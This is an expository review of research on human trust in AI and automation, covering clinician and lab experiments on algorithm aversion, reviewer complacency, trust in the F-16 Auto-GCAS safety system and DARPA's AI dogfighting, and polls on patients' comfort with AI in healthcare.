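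People may also follow advice that they report doubting. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 written cases each. For each case, they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was right. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. Clinicians rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones, compared with 84% of the right ones.

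Accepting doubtful advice can make sense to someone who has no better answer. The clinicians made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted all the advice and 52% if they had rejected it all. They also gave their ratings after deciding, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit the decision.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the best-known experiments on how people respond to a machine's errors. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, by percentile. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

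The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, another made 15 predictions and saw the results of those, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own predictions for ten more students. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

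In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human's, and the model had done better in 610 of those cases. Yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

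The first experiment's confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, help to explain the choices.

| Results people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model make errors lowered people's confidence in it to about the level of their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose to rely on their own judgment.

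Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model was not very good. Among people who saw both sets of results, its predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average, while guessing the 50th percentile for every student would have been off by about 25. But people had more reason to lose confidence in their own predictions, which were off by 27. Choosing their own predictions over the model's would have cost them little in this experiment, since the model's would have earned $1.78 on average and their own $1.38.

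The model had a much larger advantage in a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, where its errors were about half the size of people's. People who had seen it perform still chose it less often than people who had not. In the larger of two experiments on this task, with 1,036 people, this was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human. In the smaller experiment, the difference in that group could have been due to chance.

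In another experiment, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. As before, seeing the model's results made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment does not fully explain the effect. Overall, they chose the model more often than people who were comparing it with themselves, though that comparison is across separate experiments.

### Letting people adjust the output

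*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. The 288 participants were asked to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and were told that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. 76% chose it when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% did when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

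People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 4.7 on average. They made more accurate predictions than people who faced the all-or-nothing choice, mainly because more of them used the model.

In a third experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a fourth, people who could make adjustments kept more of their confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to continue using it. Limited adjustments led to better long-term performance than unlimited ones.

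Letting people slightly adjust a model's predictions is a useful way to get them to accept a model that is better than they are. But if so little control is enough to make people comfortable, their comfort is poor evidence that their oversight could stop a seriously wrong decision. For example, a person who can move a prediction by only 10 percentiles cannot correct one that is off by 40.

### Preferring the algorithm before seeing it perform

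*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often favour advice from algorithms over advice from people. Participants answered before and after receiving advice. Everyone saw the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely).

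| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attracted one stranger would be to another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to prefer human advice. In a separate experiment, 39 of the 52 people who could choose their adviser chose the algorithm over another participant.

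People's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters in national security gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

These results conflict with algorithm aversion less than the names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants did not learn how accurate their advice was, like Dietvorst's groups who had not seen the model perform. Logg and colleagues point out that those groups also chose the model more often than the human. Together, the experiments suggest that people start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes.

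High expectations may explain part of the fall in trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which changes in trust depended on people's expectations as well as on outcomes. An error lowers trust more when people did not expect it. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tolerated a model's errors less than a human's even when they had expected both to make errors, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

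The maths-test experiment fits this pattern less easily, because participants had not seen the unadjustable model make a mistake, yet only 32% chose it. But they had read its average error before choosing, which may have disappointed them in the same way. They also had to choose between the model and their own judgment and could not combine the two.

Later work has found the preference for algorithms in other tasks. Input's *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* describes experiments in which 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs and favoured an algorithm's count more as the crowds grew larger. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that people often preferred to have an algorithm make a decision, and that their preferences depended more on what they stood to gain or lose from each option than on its relative accuracy. They also tended to favour whichever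 option was the default. No general preference for or against algorithms describes all these results.

### Early errors, late errors and recovery

An early error should reduce trust more than a late one, because a new user has little other evidence. Suppose a clinician starts as confident as if she had seen a tool succeed four times and fail once, so she expects it to be right 80% of the time. If its first recommendation is wrong, her count becomes four successes in six tries, and she should expect 67%. If it is right 20 times before its first mistake, her estimate rises to 96% and then falls only to 92%.

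The order of successes and mistakes should make no difference in the end. An early mistake followed by 20 successes also leaves her at 92%. But she may stop using the tool after that mistake and never see the successes, so an early error can do lasting damage to trust even when someone weighs the evidence perfectly. It would also be sensible to give recent cases more weight if the maker had updated the tool.

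Choudhury and colleagues summarise three experiments on repeated use. Kahr and colleagues found that trust grew as people kept receiving advice from an accurate model. Yang and colleagues found that people reacted especially strongly to failures. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, people who had used a poorly performing system were slow to trust it again, and trust sometimes fell even as reliability improved. This is some evidence that early experience has lasting effects. A stricter test would give every participant the same errors on the same cases and vary only when the errors occurred.

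Choudhury's own experiment shows how easily reactions to the cases themselves can be mistaken for reactions to the AI's errors. Clinicians worked through one of two series, each starting with four right recommendations and then two wrong ones. Average trust in the first series rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four cases, then dropped to 3.56 at the fifth. Clinicians gave that fifth rating before learning that the recommendation was wrong, so they must have been reacting to the recommendation or the case.

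By the last case, trust had fallen to 3.21 in the first series but recovered from 3.54 to 4.32 in the second. The two series differed in their patients, their time limits and the placement of some later errors, any of which could explain the gap. Clinicians in both series remained willing to accept good advice after many errors. When the AI was right again at case 17, 53 of the 68 accepted its recommendation.

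Trust can also recover for reasons largely unrelated to reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. When it delivered materials successfully and displayed a happy face, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5. Trust fell to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, in which the robot gathered information, trust recovered 38% of its loss.

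A robot's apology is not evidence that it will do better next time. If the cause of the failure remains, trust restored by the apology is less well calibrated than the lower trust people had before it. A repair, a new test result or a run of successes would be a better reason to trust the robot again.

Having an AI correct a human adviser's mistakes may not do much to protect trust in that adviser either. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) compared an AI assistant that stepped in unasked, one that responded on request, and no assistant, and found no significant difference in how much trust people lost in an adviser who made errors. People evidently lose trust in human advisers after errors too, although this experiment did not measure whether they judge a machine more harshly.

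### Stated accuracy and social cues

Most clinicians will hear about a medical AI before they have seen enough cases to judge it. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imagined situations. These differed in eight features, including the AI's accuracy, whether its interface was familiar, whether the team agreed with it and whether it gave explanations.

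| Feature of the situation | Effect on the trust rating |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

On these figures, a familiar interface affected ratings about seven times as much as stated accuracy did. Age, profession and other background details predicted very little of the variation in people's general level of trust.

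The comparison depends on how far each feature varied, so the effects do not show which features matter most in general. Raising accuracy from 90% to 92% would probably matter less than replacing a strange interface with a familiar one, while raising it from 60% to 95% might matter more.

Other evidence suggests a larger role for performance. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports an experiment in which 3,000 adults from the US public compared imagined medical visits. The AI's performance affected their trust more than any other feature. Among 41 health professionals surveyed by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, clinical validation ranked above explainability as a reason for trust. In interviews for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, health professionals called accuracy a core condition of trust. The reasons people give may not match how they behave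 when several features change at once, so the Spanish experiment can reveal influences that people would not mention if asked.

Relying on colleagues can be reasonable rather than biased. If a clinician's team has used a tool for a year, their approval provides information about its performance that the maker's accuracy figure may not. Their approval is much less informative if each of them approved the tool because the others had.

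Telling people how accurate a tool is can lower their trust in it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave an average trust rating of 4.65 when the screen showed the AI's performance figures and 4.95 when it showed a standard clinical score. If they had expected the AI to be better than it was, their lower trust may have been better calibrated.

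Ratings of imagined situations cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because the AI never gives advice that turns out right or wrong. Nobody has to act on the rating or live with the result. Participants read that an interface is familiar or that a tool is "95% accurate", but they haven't used the interface for months or watched the tool make one mistake in every 20 cases. The Spanish results are therefore better evidence about first impressions than about what clinicians would do after long use. To study the effects of long use, researchers need a system that people depend on for months or years, such as the collision-avoidance system in fighter aircraft.

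A feature that raises trust ratings is not necessarily good. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and lay people in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good. A hospital that chose the design with the highest trust ratings might end up with the one that made wrong advice most persuasive.

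### One faulty drone among four

When people supervise several machines, a failure in one may lower their trust in all of them. Researchers had found this "pull-down effect" in laboratory studies. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Dolan (2024) reports that Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested it with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator.

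Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones at a time. The pilot watched the drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to attack a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

The faulty drone did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the other three. It did increase the pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted a drone more reported less work supervising it. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that their abilities differed, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart, but it had no clear effect.

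The pilots doubted the drone that failed and kept trusting the ones that worked, so their trust had what Lee and See call specificity. Their experience may have helped, as may the task, which required them to look for errors in each drone separately. With 13 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect, and Lyons cautions that others need to repeat it. Four separate drones are easier to tell apart than four functions of one language model, where a user may not know whether an error in one function is evidence about the others.

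### Why a good record leads to less checking

People with calibrated trust check a reliable system less, which saves time but can let errors pass unnoticed. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor the system less than they should.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) uses simulated players to study trust as reduced monitoring. The trusting players check their partner's behaviour until the partner has proved reliable, then check only a quarter of the rounds in one version and 4% in another. At those rates, they would miss most isolated lapses. Reduced checking still helped players cooperate in some games where anyone could make mistakes. But as mistakes became more frequent, cooperative players who relied on trust lost ground to players who never cooperated.

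The same trade-off arises when a person reviews an AI's work. Suppose each check takes two minutes and catches any error. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, the reviewer spends an average of 20 minutes for each error she finds, but if it is wrong in one case out of 100, she spends more than three hours. She can reasonably check the more accurate AI less often, unless its errors are very serious. But if she cuts back too far, more errors may get through than with the less accurate AI.

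| | Less reliable AI | More reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 10 |
| Share of cases checked | 95% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 95 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 8 |

The better AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the reviewer misses 80% of them instead of 5%. If she counts every unchecked case as a success, she will think the AI is right 99.8% of the time when it is really right 99% of the time, and she may check even less.

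It is uncertain how quickly people become complacent. Ranes and colleagues cite earlier findings that a heavy workload can make operators complacent even with unreliable automation. Yet their own aviators did not report less mental work when they used the automation more, and the researchers take this as a sign that they kept monitoring it. In Choudhury's experiment, 28 of the 68 clinicians (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation after four right ones. The rate for wrong recommendations overall was 50%, so a short run of successes did not obviously make the clinicians careless. But errors were frequent in both experiments, and use was brief: about 20 minutes for the aviators and 21 short cases for the clinicians. A clinician who has seen hundreds of good recommendations has more reason to stop checking. An institution that wants her to continue may have to select cases for review at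 random instead of letting her choose based on how much she trusts the AI.

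## Field studies of pilots: trust before and after a safety system saved lives

Researchers have been able to follow fighter pilots' trust in one automatic safety system for years. The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on its F-16s in late 2014. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. It is designed to prevent crashes in which the aircraft works properly but the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious.

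Auto-GCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. It acts without waiting for approval, which puts it at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. It is a limiting case of augmentation because the pilot makes every decision about the flight except whether to pull up to avoid hitting the ground, a decision she may be in no state to make. She can override the maneuver or switch the system off, so it prevents crashes only if pilots trust it enough to leave it on.

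### Waiting until the last moment

The aircraft's navigation system locates it on a stored digital map of the terrain. Software projects the aircraft's path and compares it with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times the force of gravity.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues cite a 2005–06 analysis which found that warnings had not lowered the rate of these crashes. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and pilots tended to switch off systems that gave false alarms. A needless automatic recovery could annoy them even more by taking control in the middle of a manoeuvre.

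To find out when a recovery would seem premature, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they felt they had to. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had acted earlier or later than they intended. The engineers measured the result in seconds, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. A height of 300 metres leaves six seconds in a descent at 50 metres per second, but only one second at 300 metres per second. The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground.

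This 1.5-second limit ruled out a warning system. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin the right manoeuvre, so any warning that leaves enough time comes at least half a second too early. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so the engineers could use the 1.5 seconds to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

They also ranked three design rules, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system can't prevent crashes if pilots switch it off. Suppose one version would prevent 98 of 100 crashes but irritates pilots, so they leave it on for only half their flights. A second version acts later and would prevent only 90, but pilots leave it on for 95% of flights. If every flight is equally risky, the first version prevents 49 crashes and the second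 about 86.

Auto-GCAS seems to have avoided most of this trade-off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that engineers designed it so that it would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. They also found that avoiding false alarms did more than anything else to win test pilots' trust.

### Test pilots and their doubts

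Work on the system began in 1984. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the system's potential to save lives. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash. Some pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. Rumours also hurt its reputation, including one that it had failed to prevent the crash of an aircraft that did not have it.

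Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots before the system reached ordinary squadrons. All had flown with it and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews, and observed test missions, conferences and social events. Most of the pilots said they would be comfortable with level 7 automation, which is surprising because their training taught them to rely on themselves.

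Eleven of the pilots also plotted their trust in the system against its capability, once for when they first encountered it and once for the present. A diagonal line represented perfect calibration. Their initial marks tended to fall below the line, and their present marks only slightly below it. The researchers suggest possible reasons for the remaining gap, including the scepticism that test pilots learn in training, limited experience with the system and the serious consequences of trusting it too much.

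The graph is weak evidence of calibration, because the pilots estimated both their trust and the system's capability. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still have put himself near the line. Koltai and colleagues also acknowledge that people who helped develop a system may view it too favourably.

Test pilots worried about too much trust as well as too little. Three of the 15 said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. Flying lower because of the system offsets some of the safety it provides.

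The display could encourage such flying. As the aircraft approaches the ground, two arrowheads, or chevrons, move in from the sides of the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, and meet just before the recovery begins. The chevrons make the system predictable and give the pilot a chance to pull up first, but they also show exactly how close to the ground he can fly. Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Koltai and colleagues proposed settling the question by comparing how low pilots flew in a simulator with and without them.

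### Three years in the squadrons

In a larger study, researchers surveyed and interviewed about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018, after the system entered ordinary use. Lyons (2021) summarised the results by year in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Moderate at best, and highly variable | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
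| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and often misunderstood it. Early errors added to their uncertainty, and policies differed between units. Some units flew with the system off, and some turned it off for formation flying. By the third year, the system was part of the pilots' training, and they understood how it behaved.

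Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, give a more favourable account of the first year. They concluded from the interviews that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The two accounts are compatible if moderate trust was appropriate for a new system that still made errors.

Explanations of those errors seem to have limited the loss of trust. In laboratory experiments, an early failure can make people abandon a tool that would have helped them. Many F-16 pilots instead blamed the hardware and kept their confidence in the system's design. This is reasonable if technicians have found and replaced a broken part. Until then, pilots have reason to trust the whole system less, because it can't prevent a crash without working hardware.

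Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation. They must have based their trust on training, practice and what they had heard from others. In the second year, instructors told pilots to practise with a related function that performs the recovery on command. This let them feel what the aircraft would do without flying dangerously close to the ground, but it didn't show them whether the automatic version would start at the right moment.

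### The rescue on video

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in a hard turn while practising combat manoeuvres over the American Southwest. Thuloweit reports in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the first thing the student heard on waking was his instructor repeating "recover" over the radio. The student saw the ground coming up fast and started to pull up, but Auto-GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright.

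The pilot would almost certainly have died without the safety system. He had been unconscious and was confused when he woke. The system acts with about 1.5 seconds to spare, and even an alert pilot needs two seconds to respond properly.

Four months later, Aviation Week published the footage from the pilot's head-up display. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes the incident as the fourth confirmed rescue since the system entered service. Lyons calls the video the "tipping point" for trust and says that by the third year it had become "kind of legendary" among pilots.

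The video could persuade pilots where a reliability figure could not, because they could watch the aircraft dive, hear the instructor and see the recovery begin when nobody in the cockpit could have started it. It also countered the belief that good pilots don't need help, since even a skilled pilot can't fly while unconscious.

### Whether the rescues raised trust

The pilots' own accounts and the timing both support the idea that the rescues raised trust, but the study did not measure trust before the first rescue. According to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), the first large survey went out in April 2015, two months after reports that the system had saved an F-16 in Syria. Trust was only moderate in the first year, even though some pilots already knew of that rescue.

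As trust rose, pilots also learned how the system worked, more of them experienced activations, and engineers improved it in response to complaints the researchers passed on. Any of these changes could have raised trust without the video. Complaints about a new kind of needless activation became more common in the second year, and engineers still had not fixed the fault in the third. Trust rose anyway, so the removal of that fault cannot explain the increase.

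The sample also shrank from 142 pilots to 77, and Lyons does not report how individual pilots' answers changed. Some sceptics may have stopped responding or left their squadrons, while new pilots arrived who had trained with the system from the start. Trust could then have risen in the surveys without any pilot changing his mind.

A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these causes either. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed answers from 142 F-16 pilots and found that those who thought the system more useful also reported using it more. A rescue could plausibly increase both, but pilots who use the system more may also come to see it as useful.

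The Air Force could have learned more by showing the video to some squadrons a few months before others and surveying all of them in between. If trust rose first in the squadrons that had seen it, the video would be the likely cause. This would have been inexpensive, but delaying the video might have left some pilots flying with the system off for longer.

These causes most likely worked together. Pilots understood the system from their training, had little reason to switch it off because it rarely activated needlessly, and saw from the rescues why they should leave it on. A dramatic video would probably have built much less trust if the system had kept interrupting their flights.

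Higher trust was probably an improvement here, because the system was reliable and pilots had trusted it too little at first. But the researchers measured trust more thoroughly than its effects on flying. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training for strafing, in which they dive to fire at targets on the ground. That may have made the dives safer or encouraged pilots to dive lower, and Lyons reports no altitude measurements that would show which.

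### Building trust with staged flights

Pilots learned to trust Auto-GCAS mostly through rescues and daily use. In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, took a different approach by starting Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to develop air-combat AI that learns and that pilots would trust. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) notes that terrain-avoidance systems in service still relied on fixed rules, and attributes this to a general lack of trust in AI.

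ACE used the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as its test problem. In August 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how AI flew a real fighter, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022 with a safety pilot aboard. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

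Officials released footage of the ACE flights and said that the AI had "performed well in general". Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that they refused to publish how often it won, citing national security. Secrecy may be justified, but it limits what outsiders can learn. The ACE footage showed that an AI could fly a fighter through combat manoeuvres, but viewers could not compare it with a human pilot, whereas pilots who saw the Auto-GCAS video knew what would have happened without the system.

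The programme also studied trust directly. Its planners wanted the AI to fly the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. A pilot who distrusts the AI will keep looking up from that work to check on it, so her attention can indicate how much she trusts it. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted L-29 training jets with sensors to track where pilots looked and how their bodies responded.

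Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. They recorded how often pilots disengaged the autonomous system, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working. These measures can detect changes in trust during a flight, which a yearly survey misses. But the researchers had not yet worked out which pilots trusted the system too much or too little. A pilot who rarely checks on the system may be complacent, or may have correctly judged that it is doing well.

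Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a way to judge a pilot's trust in an AI using three probabilities: the pilot's chance of succeeding alone, the AI's chance of succeeding, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance. Suppose a pilot would win 70% of the time and the AI 60%. If she thinks the AI would win 80% of the time, she trusts it too much, because she will leave the fight to the AI when she is more likely to win. If she thinks it would win 65% of the time, she still overestimates it but will correctly keep control.

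The method depends on knowing how likely the AI is to win a particular fight. Taylor's team tried showing pilots a running estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but found it hard to compute reliably. Pilots found a simpler indicator useful. It showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive. Taylor also points out that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes signal that the pilot should trust the AI less.

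Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that helped pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. Pilots performed those other tasks better with the aid, had a lower mental workload and trusted the AI more. The AI's control was only simulated. The aid did not improve the AI's flying, so the extra trust may reflect a more comfortable workload, better knowledge of what the AI was doing, or both.

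DARPA had planned to study trust calibration in X-62A flights in 2023. The official announcement of the dogfights and the press report on them included no measurements of trust. The published trust results come from studies in other aircraft and simulators, so they do not show whether the dogfights made pilots more willing to rely on AI.

### How little a clean record proves

The ACE team made 21 test flights in less than a year, and safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Suppose that all 21 flights had passed without a failure of any kind. If the AI had a probability p of failing on each flight, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)²¹. This equals 5% when

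p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13.

A perfect record would therefore still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 13% per flight, or roughly one flight in eight. For longer perfect records, the same calculation gives an upper limit close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
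| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row matches a later series of tests on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that software meant to keep the aircraft within safe limits passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to exceed those limits.

As the first row shows, the four Auto-GCAS rescues are weak evidence of reliability by themselves. Even if those were the only crashes the system ever had to prevent, four successes in four attempts would be consistent with a system that fails about half the time. The rescues persuaded pilots, but the evidence that the system is reliable comes mainly from years of flight testing.

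These percentages are upper limits. The true failure rate may be far lower, and engineers had other evidence from simulations before the AI flew. But the calculation assumes that every flight tested the same system, and the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The final version had a much shorter flight record, so the upper limit on its failure rate is higher.

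The flights also left out many of the difficulties of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and did not face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Even many flights without failures under these easier conditions can't show how often the AI would fail under harder ones. Auto-GCAS performs only one manoeuvre and starts it according to fixed rules, so its tests are a better guide to how it will behave next time.

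Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then led operational testing of the F-35 fighter, made a similar point about the shortage of flying time. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to travel 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The estimate uses the same calculation as the table, with a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. The Air Force had one or two aircraft for testing AI that flies the aircraft. Javorsek proposed putting the AI in whole squadrons of ordinary aircraft, with pilots supervising, and counting the hours between the times they had to take over.

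AI is now flying prototypes of a new class of uncrewed combat aircraft that will accompany piloted fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes two competing sets of software for them. When these aircraft make a mistake, pilots will need to find out why, as F-16 pilots did with the early faults in Auto-GCAS. After a mission, fighter pilots normally review what each of them did and why. Aerospace America quotes Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands an Air Force unit preparing to use the aircraft, as saying that software engineers currently have to look through the code and results, which would not work in a pilots' debriefing.

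## Surveys and rules: the demand for a human in charge

Pilots could watch a video of Auto-GCAS saving an unconscious colleague, but patients rarely see how well a medical AI works. Even so, more than half of US adults in a Gallup poll published in November 2026 were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician could review and override them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*.

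Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. This was 20 percentage points below the share of patients who were comfortable, or about 56%. The poll suggests that many clinicians underestimate their patients' openness, but the 20-point gap does not measure by how much, because one figure counts clinicians and the other counts patients. If every clinician knew that 56% of patients were comfortable, nearly all of them might answer that their patients were comfortable, and the clinicians' figure would be close to 100%.

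### Why polls give different answers

Other polls found less support. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (Lindell) reports a poll of 1,007 adults by Ohio State University's medical centre. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure.

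| Poll | What people considered | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vaidya | AI decisions on diagnosis or treatment that a clinician can override | about 56% comfortable |
| Ohio State, in Lindell | AI as part of their healthcare | 42% open to it |
| Pew, in Yam and colleagues | Their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment | 30% comfortable |
| Handler and colleagues | Doctors using AI | about 25% comfortable |

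Much of the spread in the survey results probably comes from differences in the questions. Gallup's figure is for AI that a clinician can override. Pew's question also involved a doctor, but didn't say how closely the doctor would check the AI's work.

Sampling error cannot explain the 26-point gap between Gallup and Pew. Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, gives Pew's margin as 1.8 points, but that does not account for people who refuse surveys. Pew's response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out. Pew can weight the answers to match the population's age or education, but this may not correct the result if people who avoid surveys also feel differently about AI.

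The polls differ on which way opinion is moving. Vaidya reports that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI decisions, while Ohio State's figure fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Pew found little overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve patients' health, but the share of adults under 30 who expect it to make health worse rose from 29% to 45%.

Pew's results on specific tasks are more informative than a single figure for comfort with AI. Some 78% of adults would let AI translate for a patient, and a third of those would not require a person's final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% want it to have no part in them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% called it extremely or very important to know when a provider uses AI.

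Patients in breast screening give similar answers. In a survey of 518 patients in Texas published in 2025, Ozcan and colleagues found that 71% favoured AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, while fewer than 5% accepted AI reading the scans alone. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so these patients were approving an extra check. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI support replaced the second radiologist for about 90% of scans. A woman who likes the first arrangement might object to the second, although both combine a radiologist with AI.

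### Stated comfort and actual use

Many people use AI for their health despite having doubts about it. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four US adults have asked AI for health information or advice. Gallup, which ran the survey with West Health, reports that only 4% strongly trust the accuracy of what AI tells them. In the Ohio State poll, 51% had used AI to help with important health decisions without consulting a professional, more than the 42% who were open to AI in their care.

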